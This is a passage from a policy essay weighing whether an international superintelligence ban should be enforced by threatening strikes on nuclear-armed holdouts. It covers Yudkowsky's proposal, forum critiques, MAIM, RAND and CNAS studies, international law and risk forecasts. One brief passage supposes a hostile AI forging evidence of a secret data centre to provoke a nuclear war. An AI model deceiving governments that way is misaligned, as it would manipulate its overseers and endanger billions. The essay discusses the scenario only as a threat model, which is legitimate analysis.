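At a 95 per cent risk per project, a leaky ban that stops four of five projects is nearly worthless, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain. At 10 per cent, it removes three quarters of the danger without anyone bombing a nuclear power. However, assuming that the projects' risks are independent overstates the ban's benefit. If the 10 per cent mostly reflects doubt about whether present methods produce a lethal superintelligence, then either all five projects are deadly or none is, and stopping four achieves little beyond delay. Tolerating one holdout may also tempt other states to leave the ban.

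The lower figure also undermines the claim that informed leaders have no motive to build. At a 10 per cent risk, a leader gains in expectation from building if the prize is worth more than a ninth of what they stand to lose. Such a leader is much closer to the reckless leader on the book's website, whose threshold was a nineteenth, than to the leader who sees AI as suicide. So MIRI's weaker premise makes it easier to recruit supporters for a ban, but it also means that a state could understand the danger and still want to break the ban.

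A commenter on a reposted copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the dispute was entirely about how likely AI doom is. If the risk is about 1 per cent, he wrote, nearly everyone agrees that Yudkowsky's proposals are "deranged", and if it is 50 per cent or more, everyone becomes a "Butlerian Jihadist" (in the *Dune* novels, a crusader against thinking machines). That seems roughly right at those two levels, but many expert estimates fall between them, where the probability of doom alone can't settle the dispute.

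### What leaders would have to believe

The policy needs a coalition, which will form only if the leaders of the main powers believe that superintelligence would kill them. The same belief is supposed to explain why the coalition would seldom have to fight. This reasoning is not circular, because evidence strong enough to unite the United States and China would probably persuade many other governments too, especially if both rivals vouched for it.

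The threat to bomb a nuclear power matters only if at least one nuclear-armed state rejects the ban. Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting the ban, there would be a 30 per cent chance of at least one refusal. The true figure might be lower, because governments influence each other and some of the seven would struggle to get enough chips. It might also be higher, because a country has more to gain from continuing when everyone else stops, even if it was years behind.

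A state that has refused everything short of force is also unlikely to be typical. It has heard the evidence and endured the sanctions, so it is probably unusually confident that its AI is safe or that the coalition is bluffing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of potential holdouts are cautious, and that 90 per cent of these would give in to sanctions and 95 per cent to a threat of force. The other 10 per cent are stubborn, and only 10 per cent of them would give in to sanctions and 20 per cent to a threat. Before sanctions, a threat would work on 87.5 per cent of potential holdouts. Among those that have held out against sanctions, half are stubborn, and a threat would work on only 57.5 per cent. If the coalition strikes whenever a threat fails, and each strike has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the threat adds 8.5 percentage points to the risk of war after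 sanctions have failed, compared with 2.5 before they are imposed.

Judging the threat by how most governments would react is misleading. Announcing the policy early, as Yudkowsky wants, might help a little, since a stubborn government would find it easier to give way before it had spent years and a lot of money on its project.

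## The case that the threat is self-defeating or wrong

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, a writer who goes by titotal answered it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023). Titotal conceded that the threat may well make sense for Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is nearly certain. But most of the forum's readers put the odds much lower, and titotal argued that for them the threat would add a risk of nuclear war without removing any risk from AI.

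### An ultimatum from Beijing

titotal turns the threat around. Suppose Xi Jinping announces that AI is an imminent danger to human survival, and that China will bomb the data centres of Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. titotal puts the chance of American compliance below 1 per cent. Washington would suspect a bluff. It would also expect more ultimatums if it gave in, first from China and then from other countries that had seen the method work, so giving in might create more danger of war than holding out. It would probably speed up its AI research instead, with less care for safety, hoping that AI could provide a defence against nuclear weapons. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down, having achieved nothing, or start bombing.

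The political scientist James Fearon argues, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that a nuclear-armed state can answer any coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, if the matter is important enough to it. He doubts that even a country with an unrivalled arms industry could coerce North Korea. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, writes that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out retaliatory threats. A holdout might well conclude that the coalition would not carry out its threat either.

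But titotal's example differs from the proposal in important ways. A forum commenter, RobertM, pointed out that a blackmailer wants concessions and will come back for more, whereas the coalition wants only that no data centre anywhere can do large training runs. China also sacrifices nothing in the example, while a coalition that has shut down its own clusters and admitted inspectors has better evidence that it isn't just trying to weaken a rival. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, expected governments to start with polite requests and move on to diplomacy and sanctions long before they threatened anyone. So 1 per cent is probably too low for the actual proposal, although nobody has a good way of estimating the right number.

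titotal replied by comparing two treaties, identical except that one of them allows the bombing of nuclear-armed states. The treaties differ, titotal argued, only if such a state starts building a cluster, and then the clause leads straight back to nuclear blackmail. This overlooks states that never start building because of the clause. The more of them it deters, the less war risk it adds and the fewer runs the coalition has to bomb.

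titotal did allow that the clause might work after a "warning shot". If an AI trained on a cluster of the size used for GPT-4 had already killed millions of people, both sides might see large clusters as something worse than nuclear weapons. This concedes a lot, because Yudkowsky's coalition consists of governments that are already convinced. But it matters what convinced them. A disaster that everyone saw would probably convince the holdout too. If the United States and China were relying on expert arguments, or on secret tests of their own systems, the holdout would have seen much less evidence and could reasonably suspect the two leading AI powers of protecting their lead.

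### Better tools in an alarmed world

titotal's second argument is that a world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. It could spend trillions of dollars on alignment research and get the best scientists in every field to work on it. It could cut a defiant state off from chips and the internet. AI risk should therefore be lower in that world than in ours, which weakens the case for a strike.

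If alignment research had already cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, the added risk of war at which expected deaths break even would fall from 16 percentage points to 4.8.

However, the coalition's safety research lowers the risk from the holdout's project only if the holdout uses it. The coalition could publish its methods, but a government in a hurry might skip them, and a state that has rejected everyone else's view of the danger is unlikely to be the most careful developer. Sanctions and chip controls make holdouts rarer, but they don't help against a state that continues despite them. Daniel_Eth similarly argued that nobody wants military threats where milder measures would do, but that a few states might carry on regardless.

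Larks, another commenter, defended force more generally, arguing that part of how governments take murder seriously is that the police will shoot a murderer who violently resists arrest. David Mathers answered that this reasoning would justify state violence against any threat. The analogy also fits nuclear-armed states poorly, because Larks described law as resting on "irresistible violence" and these states can resist. The police would look very hard for another way to stop a suspect if arresting him might kill most of the city.

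A commenter called dsj noted that most treaties do not rely on force. States usually keep them because they fear sanctions, or because the other parties would stop complying too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't authorise anyone to bomb reactors, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. Another commenter, UriKatz, thought an AI treaty could rule out starting a nuclear war under any circumstances and still have plenty of ways to enforce its terms.

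But retaliation in kind would be a poor way to enforce an AI ban. When a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise their own tariffs, but the partners in an AI ban could respond in kind only by training large systems themselves, which they believe might kill them. A ban without military enforcement would therefore depend mostly on sanctions and control of the chip supply.

### An AI that wants a war

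titotal also worried that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. It would not need to build anything in a nuclear-armed country. It could fabricate evidence of a secret cluster in Russia, much as false claims about Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion, and leave the coalition to threaten Russia over a cluster that did not exist.

RobertM replied that if such an AI exists, humanity has already lost, and that a nuclear war would also do the AI a lot of harm. Daniel_Eth thought it very unlikely that an AI that could outwit all of humanity and survive without it would need a war over imaginary data centres. They are probably right about a superintelligence. But a weaker, more reckless AI might try the same deception, and so might a government that wanted a rival's industry bombed.

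Forged evidence is especially dangerous under *Article XII* because a single party may act on it without a prior vote. The coalition could reduce the danger by requiring independent inspectors, or both the United States and China, to confirm the evidence before a strike. Confirmation would take some time, and the second option would give each country a veto.

### Reassurance and resilience

The RAND strategists who oppose threats of attack have different reasons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the mutual sabotage of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and some of their objections apply less to an enforced ban. For example, they saw no obvious threshold at which to attack, whereas the ban sets a numerical one.

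Another of their objections applies fully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote them as arguing that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having its rivals destroy it. The programme is gone either way, so the threat gives the state little reason to halt.

Suppose the holdout values its programme at V, a strike would do extra damage D to people and property, and the coalition has a probability p of striking successfully. Leave aside the cost of any wider war. If complying scores 0, because the holdout simply gives up the programme, then defying scores

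(1 − p) × V − p × D

If the threat has a 90 per cent chance of being carried out, the holdout still does better by defying when it values the programme more than nine times as much as avoiding the extra damage. A government that expects superintelligence to make it the most powerful in the world could easily value the programme that highly.

The coalition might instead combine its threat with a reward, which the same formula suggests could be fairly small if the threat is strong. If the holdout values its programme at 100 (V), D is 5 and p is 90 per cent, defying scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so any reward worth more than 5.5 would make complying the better choice. Mueller, in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue for as long as the recipient behaves well. The coalition could, for instance, supply AI services for as long as the former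 holdout admitted inspectors. But rewarding holdouts might encourage other states to become holdouts.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats can be useful even when they fail to deter a state. If the threats escalate gradually, the state's reaction to each step reveals how determined it is before anyone does something drastic. Supporters of an enforced ban reply that a strike stops the training run even if the threat fails.

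Two of the three RAND authors have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI programmes and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also hide, disperse and harden its data centres so that nobody could gain much by attacking them. Most importantly, it would prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and other harms from AI. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM does the opposite by making first strikes part of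 the system.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give to rivals. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however the race to advanced AI goes and keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

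Both strategies respond well to the fear that AI will cause a war between great powers, but much less well to the fear that it will kill everyone, because no one would be left to recover. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with serious but separate dangers along the way. If he is right, governments will have time to learn from early accidents. If Yudkowsky is right that the first superintelligence will be fatal, preparing for disasters won't help, continued investment in AI will hasten extinction, and a promise not to attack will rule out the last way to stop a holdout.

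### The law on striking first

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list the only three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. In the case of the United States and China, they find it extremely unlikely that AI development would count as an imminent armed attack. Because the Charter also forbids threats, the coalition would need a legal basis for announcing its policy as well as for carrying it out.

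The claim of self-defence is especially weak for runs just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, since DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that limit without causing a catastrophe. Supporters might answer that "imminent" should mean the last chance to act, since nobody knows which run will be fatal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. These are reasons to change or reinterpret the law, but as it stands, a unilateral strike on these grounds would probably be illegal. Mueller likewise notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not.

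The Security Council offers a lawful route to preventive action. In 2004, a high-level UN panel considered whether a state may use force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Kirgis (2004) explains in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel* that the panel said a state with good arguments and evidence should put them to the Council, which can authorise such action if it chooses.

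However, any of the five permanent members can veto such action. Among the possible nuclear-armed holdouts, Russia, France and Britain could each veto a strike on themselves. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto, although a permanent member might veto a strike on them. The coalition might therefore get authorisation to strike some nuclear powers, but not Russia, the country in Yudkowsky's example.

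North Korea had withdrawn from the NPT by the time of its 2006 nuclear test, and Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that followed as a precedent for acting against a state that has left an agreement. The Security Council approved those sanctions, so they do little to justify an airstrike without its approval.

The law is more permissive about sabotage. Corn and Jensen think that many cyber operations, such as corrupting a rival's AI training data, would fall short of a use of force. Some might still be unlawful interference in the rival's affairs, but carefully designed ones might break no rule. A coalition would therefore have some lawful options between sanctions and bombing.

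Bombing raises different legal issues, as Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early 2026 illustrate. Legal analysts wrote in Just Security that Iran's bombardment "undeniably initiated an international armed conflict" with the two countries. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concluded that the attacks on the data centres were probably war crimes against civilians. A building used only for a banned training run would be easier to justify as a target, but a large data centre may also run hospital records or payment systems. *Article XII* tells the parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker a lot of discretion.

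An airstrike that violated the UN Charter would make allies harder to recruit, and it would let the holdout present its retaliation as self-defence against an armed attack. These practical problems matter even to someone who expects extinction and would reasonably break the law to prevent it.

### Preventive war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. An unsanctioned training run might meet the last two conditions, but it does not seem to meet the first. The holdout does not intend to kill anyone with its AI, and its own people would die along with everyone else.

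In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) rejects Walzer's rights-based argument and asks which general rule about preventive war would have the best consequences. He concludes that a general permission to attack distant threats would make war too frequent and too routine. He would allow a narrower exception for serious threats from rogue states, but not for threats whose gravity is unconnected with the target's deliberate actions. AI fits this exception awkwardly because the holdout trains its system deliberately, but any catastrophe would be an accident. The holdout also need not be a rogue state in any ordinary sense, since it could be a democracy that sincerely believes its AI is safe.

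Luban's worry about general rules is a good reason to take titotal's example seriously. If a sincere fear of AI entitles a government to bomb another country's data centres, it would also entitle China to bomb California. Any country can adopt a policy of striking first, and Henry Shue (2005), responding to Luban's article, asks whether such a policy makes the world safer or more dangerous for the country that adopts it.

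Supporters of the ban can reply that they want a much narrower rule, one that allows force only after a breach of a written, measurable limit, and only by states that observe the limit themselves. That would exclude Xi's ultimatum. But the exception may not stay narrow. A government that thought a rival's virus research endangered the whole world could use the same reasoning to justify bombing the laboratory.

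Any defensible rule would also require a strike to be proportionate, as *Article XII* does. Whether a strike is proportionate depends on which harms the coalition counts. If it counts only the damage to the data centre and the people nearby, almost any strike to prevent a possible extinction is proportionate. If it also counts the nuclear war that the holdout has threatened, the test comes close to the break-even calculation. The coalition should count the deaths from a nuclear response, even if it argues that the holdout alone would be responsible for them, because it would have known that the response was likely and many of the dead would be in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute.

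### Risks that nobody agreed to

titotal gives another example to show why the policy seems wrong even where there is no danger of nuclear war. Uganda starts building an AI to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Outsiders order it to stop, under a treaty that it never signed, and bomb it when it refuses. RobertM thought this too unlikely to matter, because Uganda would have to start a project, for innocent reasons, that would predictably end in an airstrike.

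The unfairness objection doesn't depend on the example of Uganda. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Other members can suggest amendments, but at first only the United States and China decide whether to adopt them. A country like India would have to choose between accepting rules it could not change and becoming a possible target. A more representative council would weaken this objection but might take longer to act.

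The strongest moral objection is that a nuclear war would kill people who never agreed to run the risk, including billions in countries on neither side. RobertM answers that the training run also endangers people without their consent. He argues that nobody has a right to make others play Russian roulette, and that a state training a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing much the same thing.

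*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, argues that no scientific or military goal could justify AI development that led to human extinction, and that states should therefore take precautions. The paper relies on the human right to life, but a strike to stop AI training, or a nuclear response to it, would kill people who have the same right.

The comparison with Russian roulette also leaves out the retaliation. In a closer analogy, the man with the revolver is also holding a grenade in a crowded room, and has promised to drop it if anyone touches him. He would be mostly to blame if the grenade went off, but someone thinking of tackling him should still ask whether the revolver or the grenade is likely to kill more people. People face a risk they did not choose whatever the coalition does, so the absence of consent doesn't settle the matter for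 either side.

If people had a say in whether to strike, they might disagree because their interests differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but add 20 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear war. Suppose the war would kill 80 per cent of people in the countries that fought it and 30 per cent of people elsewhere, mostly through famine. The strike would then lower everyone's risk of dying from AI by 8 points. It would raise the risk of dying from the war by 6 points for people outside the warring countries, leaving them slightly safer overall, and by 16 points for people inside them, leaving them in more danger.

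On these figures, the strike helps its supposed victims, people in neutral countries, and harms the coalition's own citizens. That gives the coalition's leaders a strong reason not to carry out their threat, and the holdout can work this out.

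## The view that the danger of war is already there

Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks over AI are likely with or without a treaty, because states that fear domination by a rival will sabotage its AI project. If they are right, even a coalition that rules out strikes faces some risk of nuclear war, which is w0 in the calculation. Supporters and critics of the strike policy often compare it instead with a world in which nobody attacks anybody over AI.

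### Deterrence by sabotage

The leader in a race to superintelligence might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to overpower rival states. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they have a reason to stop the project even without knowing which would happen. Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. Under MAIM, a state has less reason to race for superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

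The attacks would start with spies finding out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers would then quietly damage the training run so that the finished system worked badly. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable the cooling equipment or power plants that a data centre needs. Strikes on the data centre itself are among the most extreme options, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would need them. Delaney lists even more extreme steps that China might take to stop American AI, including tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step up in severity is much less likely than the one before.

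In describing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will threaten each other's projects anyway, and they recommend that governments make the standoff safer by preparing for sabotage and agreeing on how it would escalate. A reader can accept the prediction and think the recommendation is terrible, and the prediction alone is enough to show that w0 is above zero.

A state that fears domination would behave differently from Yudkowsky's coalition, which fears extinction. It might attack a project even if it were certain that the AI was safe, since a safe superintelligence would be more useful to its rival. It might also keep training its own systems, because it objects to being behind, not to superintelligence itself. It would mainly want to attack the leader, whereas the coalition would attack any state that broke the ban, however far behind its AI was. Domination by a foreign power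 is less bad than extinction, so the state should accept less risk of nuclear war to avoid being dominated, though leaders who expect to lose power may disagree.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
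- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying Delaney's figures gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, that sabotage slows AI development by six months or more. This is not the chance of war. War is most likely if China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, a case that the 25 per cent leaves out. On Delaney's figures, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent.

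Delaney does not estimate the risk of nuclear war, but his figures can be combined with invented ones to illustrate it. Suppose nuclear war follows 1 per cent of the time if the United States backs down and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The total risk, w0, is then about 1.9 per cent. Raising the 10 per cent to 30 per cent brings the total to about 5.3 per cent. For w0 to reach 15 per cent, nearly nine in ten American refusals to back down would have to end in nuclear war.

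These totals could be too low, because they leave out attacks that cause a shorter delay and attacks by other countries. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has no other way to compete. The totals could also be too high. If Washington expects China to attack, and expects to give in when it does, it may decide not to race, which would leave China with nothing to attack.

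The 70 per cent figure rests largely on the idea that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does most AI research. China would probably notice this, because it has good spies and American laboratories have weak security. But a superintelligence might find it hard to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney points out that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable all its weapons might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

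Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, which could be too expensive or fail. He also thinks that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, although it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. A Chinese government that shared these views would fear an American lead less than Delaney's first claim assumes.

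China's case for attacking is that the United States could not credibly promise to leave it alone, because the usual international pressures would no longer hold a dominant America to its word. But China might reasonably hold off because it feared retaliation or thought it could stay close enough behind by stealing American models.

Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which could lead the United States to back down. China might also make backing down easier by offering to limit its own AI. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear-armed state can answer coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, which is another reason to doubt that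 the United States would simply give in.

### When a government would be tempted to attack

A government that fears domination can make its own break-even calculation. Suppose China's leaders think that domination by the United States would be half as bad as a nuclear war, and that bombing American data centres would cut the chance of domination from 60 to 50 per cent. They should accept at most 5 percentage points of added risk of nuclear war. If they expect the United States to rebuild and finish the project two years later, the strike hardly lowers the chance of domination, and they should accept almost no added risk.

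The essay *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a model to estimate that strikes on computing power would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and never by more than three if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. A delay of several years would require hitting dozens of sites. Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's AI chips would make little difference by itself, because the country would soon install more. The model may underestimate the delay because it assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, whereas investors and insurers would be wary of data centres that might be bombed.

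These results make a Chinese strike look especially unlikely. China would have more targets to hit than the United States would, and its forces are less able to reach them. Destroying the factories that supply American AI would also cut off many of the chips that China buys or smuggles. Delaney's 60 per cent estimate for a Chinese attack that causes at least six months' delay therefore seems high, unless China could cause that delay with cyberattacks.

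According to the essay, a government would consider strikes only if it believed that its rival was on the verge of superintelligence, that the rival was likely to use it aggressively, and that the risk of retaliation was acceptable. Bombing chip factories works best early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, but at that stage there is little evidence that superintelligence is coming. Once the evidence is convincing, the attacker has to attack the data centres. The pressure to strike is therefore probably greatest at a late stage, when a strike would have to hit more targets and would achieve less.

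States have already attacked data centres, but not to stop AI training. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres was a response to an American military operation, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. The attack shows that a state already at war will hit data centres, but not that a state at peace would start a war to stop a training run.

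### The row over Chinese data centres

Most writing on MAIM is about a possible Chinese attack on the United States. In late summer 2026, a public argument broke out about a possible US attack on China. Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, published his CNAS study on 27 August, and newspapers soon reported that he wanted the United States to consider bombing China.

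The executive summary of the CNAS study is much milder than that. Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from getting AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI. The summary does not mention military strikes.

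According to press accounts, Stokes asks the government in the body of the study to examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on Chinese data centres before China has developed AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and consider whether the attack might lead to a general war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, quotes him as calling such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

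Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this with an earlier generation of policymakers, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and based their policy on that science.

Some coverage conflated the study with the event. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the study's warning that bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations with China, then continues with the remark from the event as though it were the next sentence. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as Stokes's advice rather than as something to consider.

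William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future uses "the height of recklessness". A Chinese-language commentary, 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), was equally hostile. It accepted that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly would still poison the atmosphere.

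The episode is weak evidence that the United States would attack, because Stokes was asking for plans and governments plan for many wars they never fight. But it shows that the idea of attacking has spread beyond people who fear extinction. Stokes worries that China might get AGI first, and he wants the United States to keep developing its own AI. The discussion could itself raise w0 a little, if Chinese leaders take it as a sign of American intentions and prepare to retaliate or strike first.

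### Whether the standoff would hold

Critics of MAIM doubt that anyone could tell when an AI project had become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a country can enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so no one step seems worth a war. CNAS's study raises the similar problem that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight.

Delaney's survey of the debate includes two replies from defenders of MAIM. One is that vague limits can still deter. No one has spelled out what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. The other is that small attacks can show where the limits are. If China began with cyberattacks, the United States would learn how seriously China took the matter while there was still time to negotiate.

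Both replies are reasonable for cyberattacks and minor sabotage but less convincing for bombing, because a state that misjudges a vague limit may not discover its mistake until missiles arrive.

Another criticism is that sabotage doesn't last. MAD has held for decades partly because each side can always retaliate, however many weapons the other builds. A sabotaged state, by contrast, can repair the damage and protect itself better next time. Many cyberattacks work only once, because the victim can then fix the software flaw that let the hackers in. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* concludes that a state that wants superintelligence badly enough will eventually succeed. Bombing might even help the state's leading laboratory, because the government could respond by giving it most of the remaining chips.

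Delaney counters that AI chips are still concentrated in a few places, and that moving them underground would take years and a lot of money. Delaney adds that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely say that it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use the finished system for anything important. But Delaney agrees that a standoff could last for decades only if each side could check what the other was doing. Otherwise, both would be tempted to build superintelligence in secret first.

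The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into nuclear war. Someone who wanted to make MAIM safer could put data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also limit the data centres' defences against hackers, because a rival that can succeed with a cyberattack has less reason to send missiles, though criminals and terrorists could exploit the weaker defences too. Someone who preferred an American lead would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

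Delaney thinks reasonable people will disagree about whether MAIM is worth having, because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how hard alignment is to solve. If a nuclear winter would be terrible enough and MAIM makes one likely enough, avoiding escalation matters most. If nobody can solve alignment without a long pause, forcing the United States to slow down may be worth some strikes and some risk of war. People also disagree about how good or bad it would be for China to share control of the future. Apart from the question about China, the dispute about MAIM is much like the one about enforcing a ban.

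### What this does to the calculation

If rivals might fight over AI anyway, a coalition may have less to lose by striking, depending on what other states' attacks would have done. The table gives four invented cases. In each, the coalition's strike has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and lowers AI risk by 10 percentage points. All four assume that extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the war, and that no other state attacks the holdout if the coalition does.

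| If the coalition doesn't strike | w0 | War risk added by striking | AI risk removed | Break-even war risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else attacks | 0% | 20 points | 10 points | 16 points |
| 50% chance that another state attacks, just as effectively and safely | 10% | 10 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| 50% chance that another state attacks, with a 30% chance of war and only 6 points of AI risk removed | 15% | 5 points | 7 points | 11.2 points |
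| 15% chance of nuclear war from an unrelated dispute | 15% | 17 points | 10 points | 16 points |

If nobody else would attack, the strike adds too much war risk to justify the AI risk it removes. If another state might carry out an equally good attack, the coalition's strike adds half as much war risk, but it also removes half as much AI risk, since the other state might have stopped the run anyway. The ratio between the two risks is unchanged, so the strike is still not justified.

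The strike is worthwhile only if it would replace a clumsier attack. A frightened state acting alone might have worse intelligence, give less warning, or hit targets that made retaliation more likely. If the United States and China acted together, the holdout would also have fewer powerful allies to help it. These are plausible reasons to think the coalition's strike would be safer, but supporters have to argue for them rather than just point out that the world is already dangerous.

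The existing danger of war might come from an unrelated dispute, such as a crisis over Taiwan, which striking the data centre would not resolve. If the crisis carries a 15 per cent chance of war and the strike an independent 20 per cent chance, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. The strike therefore adds 17 points, almost as much as the 20 it would add without the crisis.

### Whether a ban would lower the risk

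The risk of war in an AI race is also the wrong value for w0, because the choice at issue arises only after the United States and China have agreed to a ban. Delaney's figures are for a race between the two countries. If both had stopped large training runs, and each could verify that the other had, neither would need to attack the other's data centres for fear of being overtaken. Most of the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would disappear. The remaining danger would come from states that feared the holdout and from members that suspected each other of cheating.

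That suspicion could be dangerous, because a secret project has more to gain when everyone else has stopped, and a government that discovers one may feel that it has very little time to respond. Kreps and colleagues report that the contributors to their volume think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. If inspectors could not tell a permitted data centre from a forbidden one, a ban might remove some reasons for war but leave the most urgent one.

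Even so, an agreement that both countries could verify would probably leave w0 lower than an unrestricted race would. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. This falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres. Delaney thinks research on verification is worth funding whatever one thinks of MAIM, since any later agreement would need it.

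If a ban does make war less likely, the clause that allows strikes on nuclear powers may not contribute to that reduction. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 5 per cent in an unrestricted race, 2 per cent under a ban without the clause, and 3 per cent under a ban with it. A supporter could truthfully say that the ban with the clause is safer than the race, even though the clause makes war more likely. On these figures, the clause would lower the risk of war only if a ban without it had more than a one in three chance of collapsing back into a race.

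## How much AI risk a strike would remove

The break-even calculation uses the amount by which a strike would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. To estimate this, the coalition has to judge how likely a catastrophe is if it leaves the data centre alone, and how much of that risk destroying the data centre would remove. Experts have argued about the first question for years, but far fewer people have worked on the second, which may well matter more to the decision.

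### Surveys and forecasts

Some of the newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy, since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title in forecasting tournaments, and they stayed accurate for several years afterwards.

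In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

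| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

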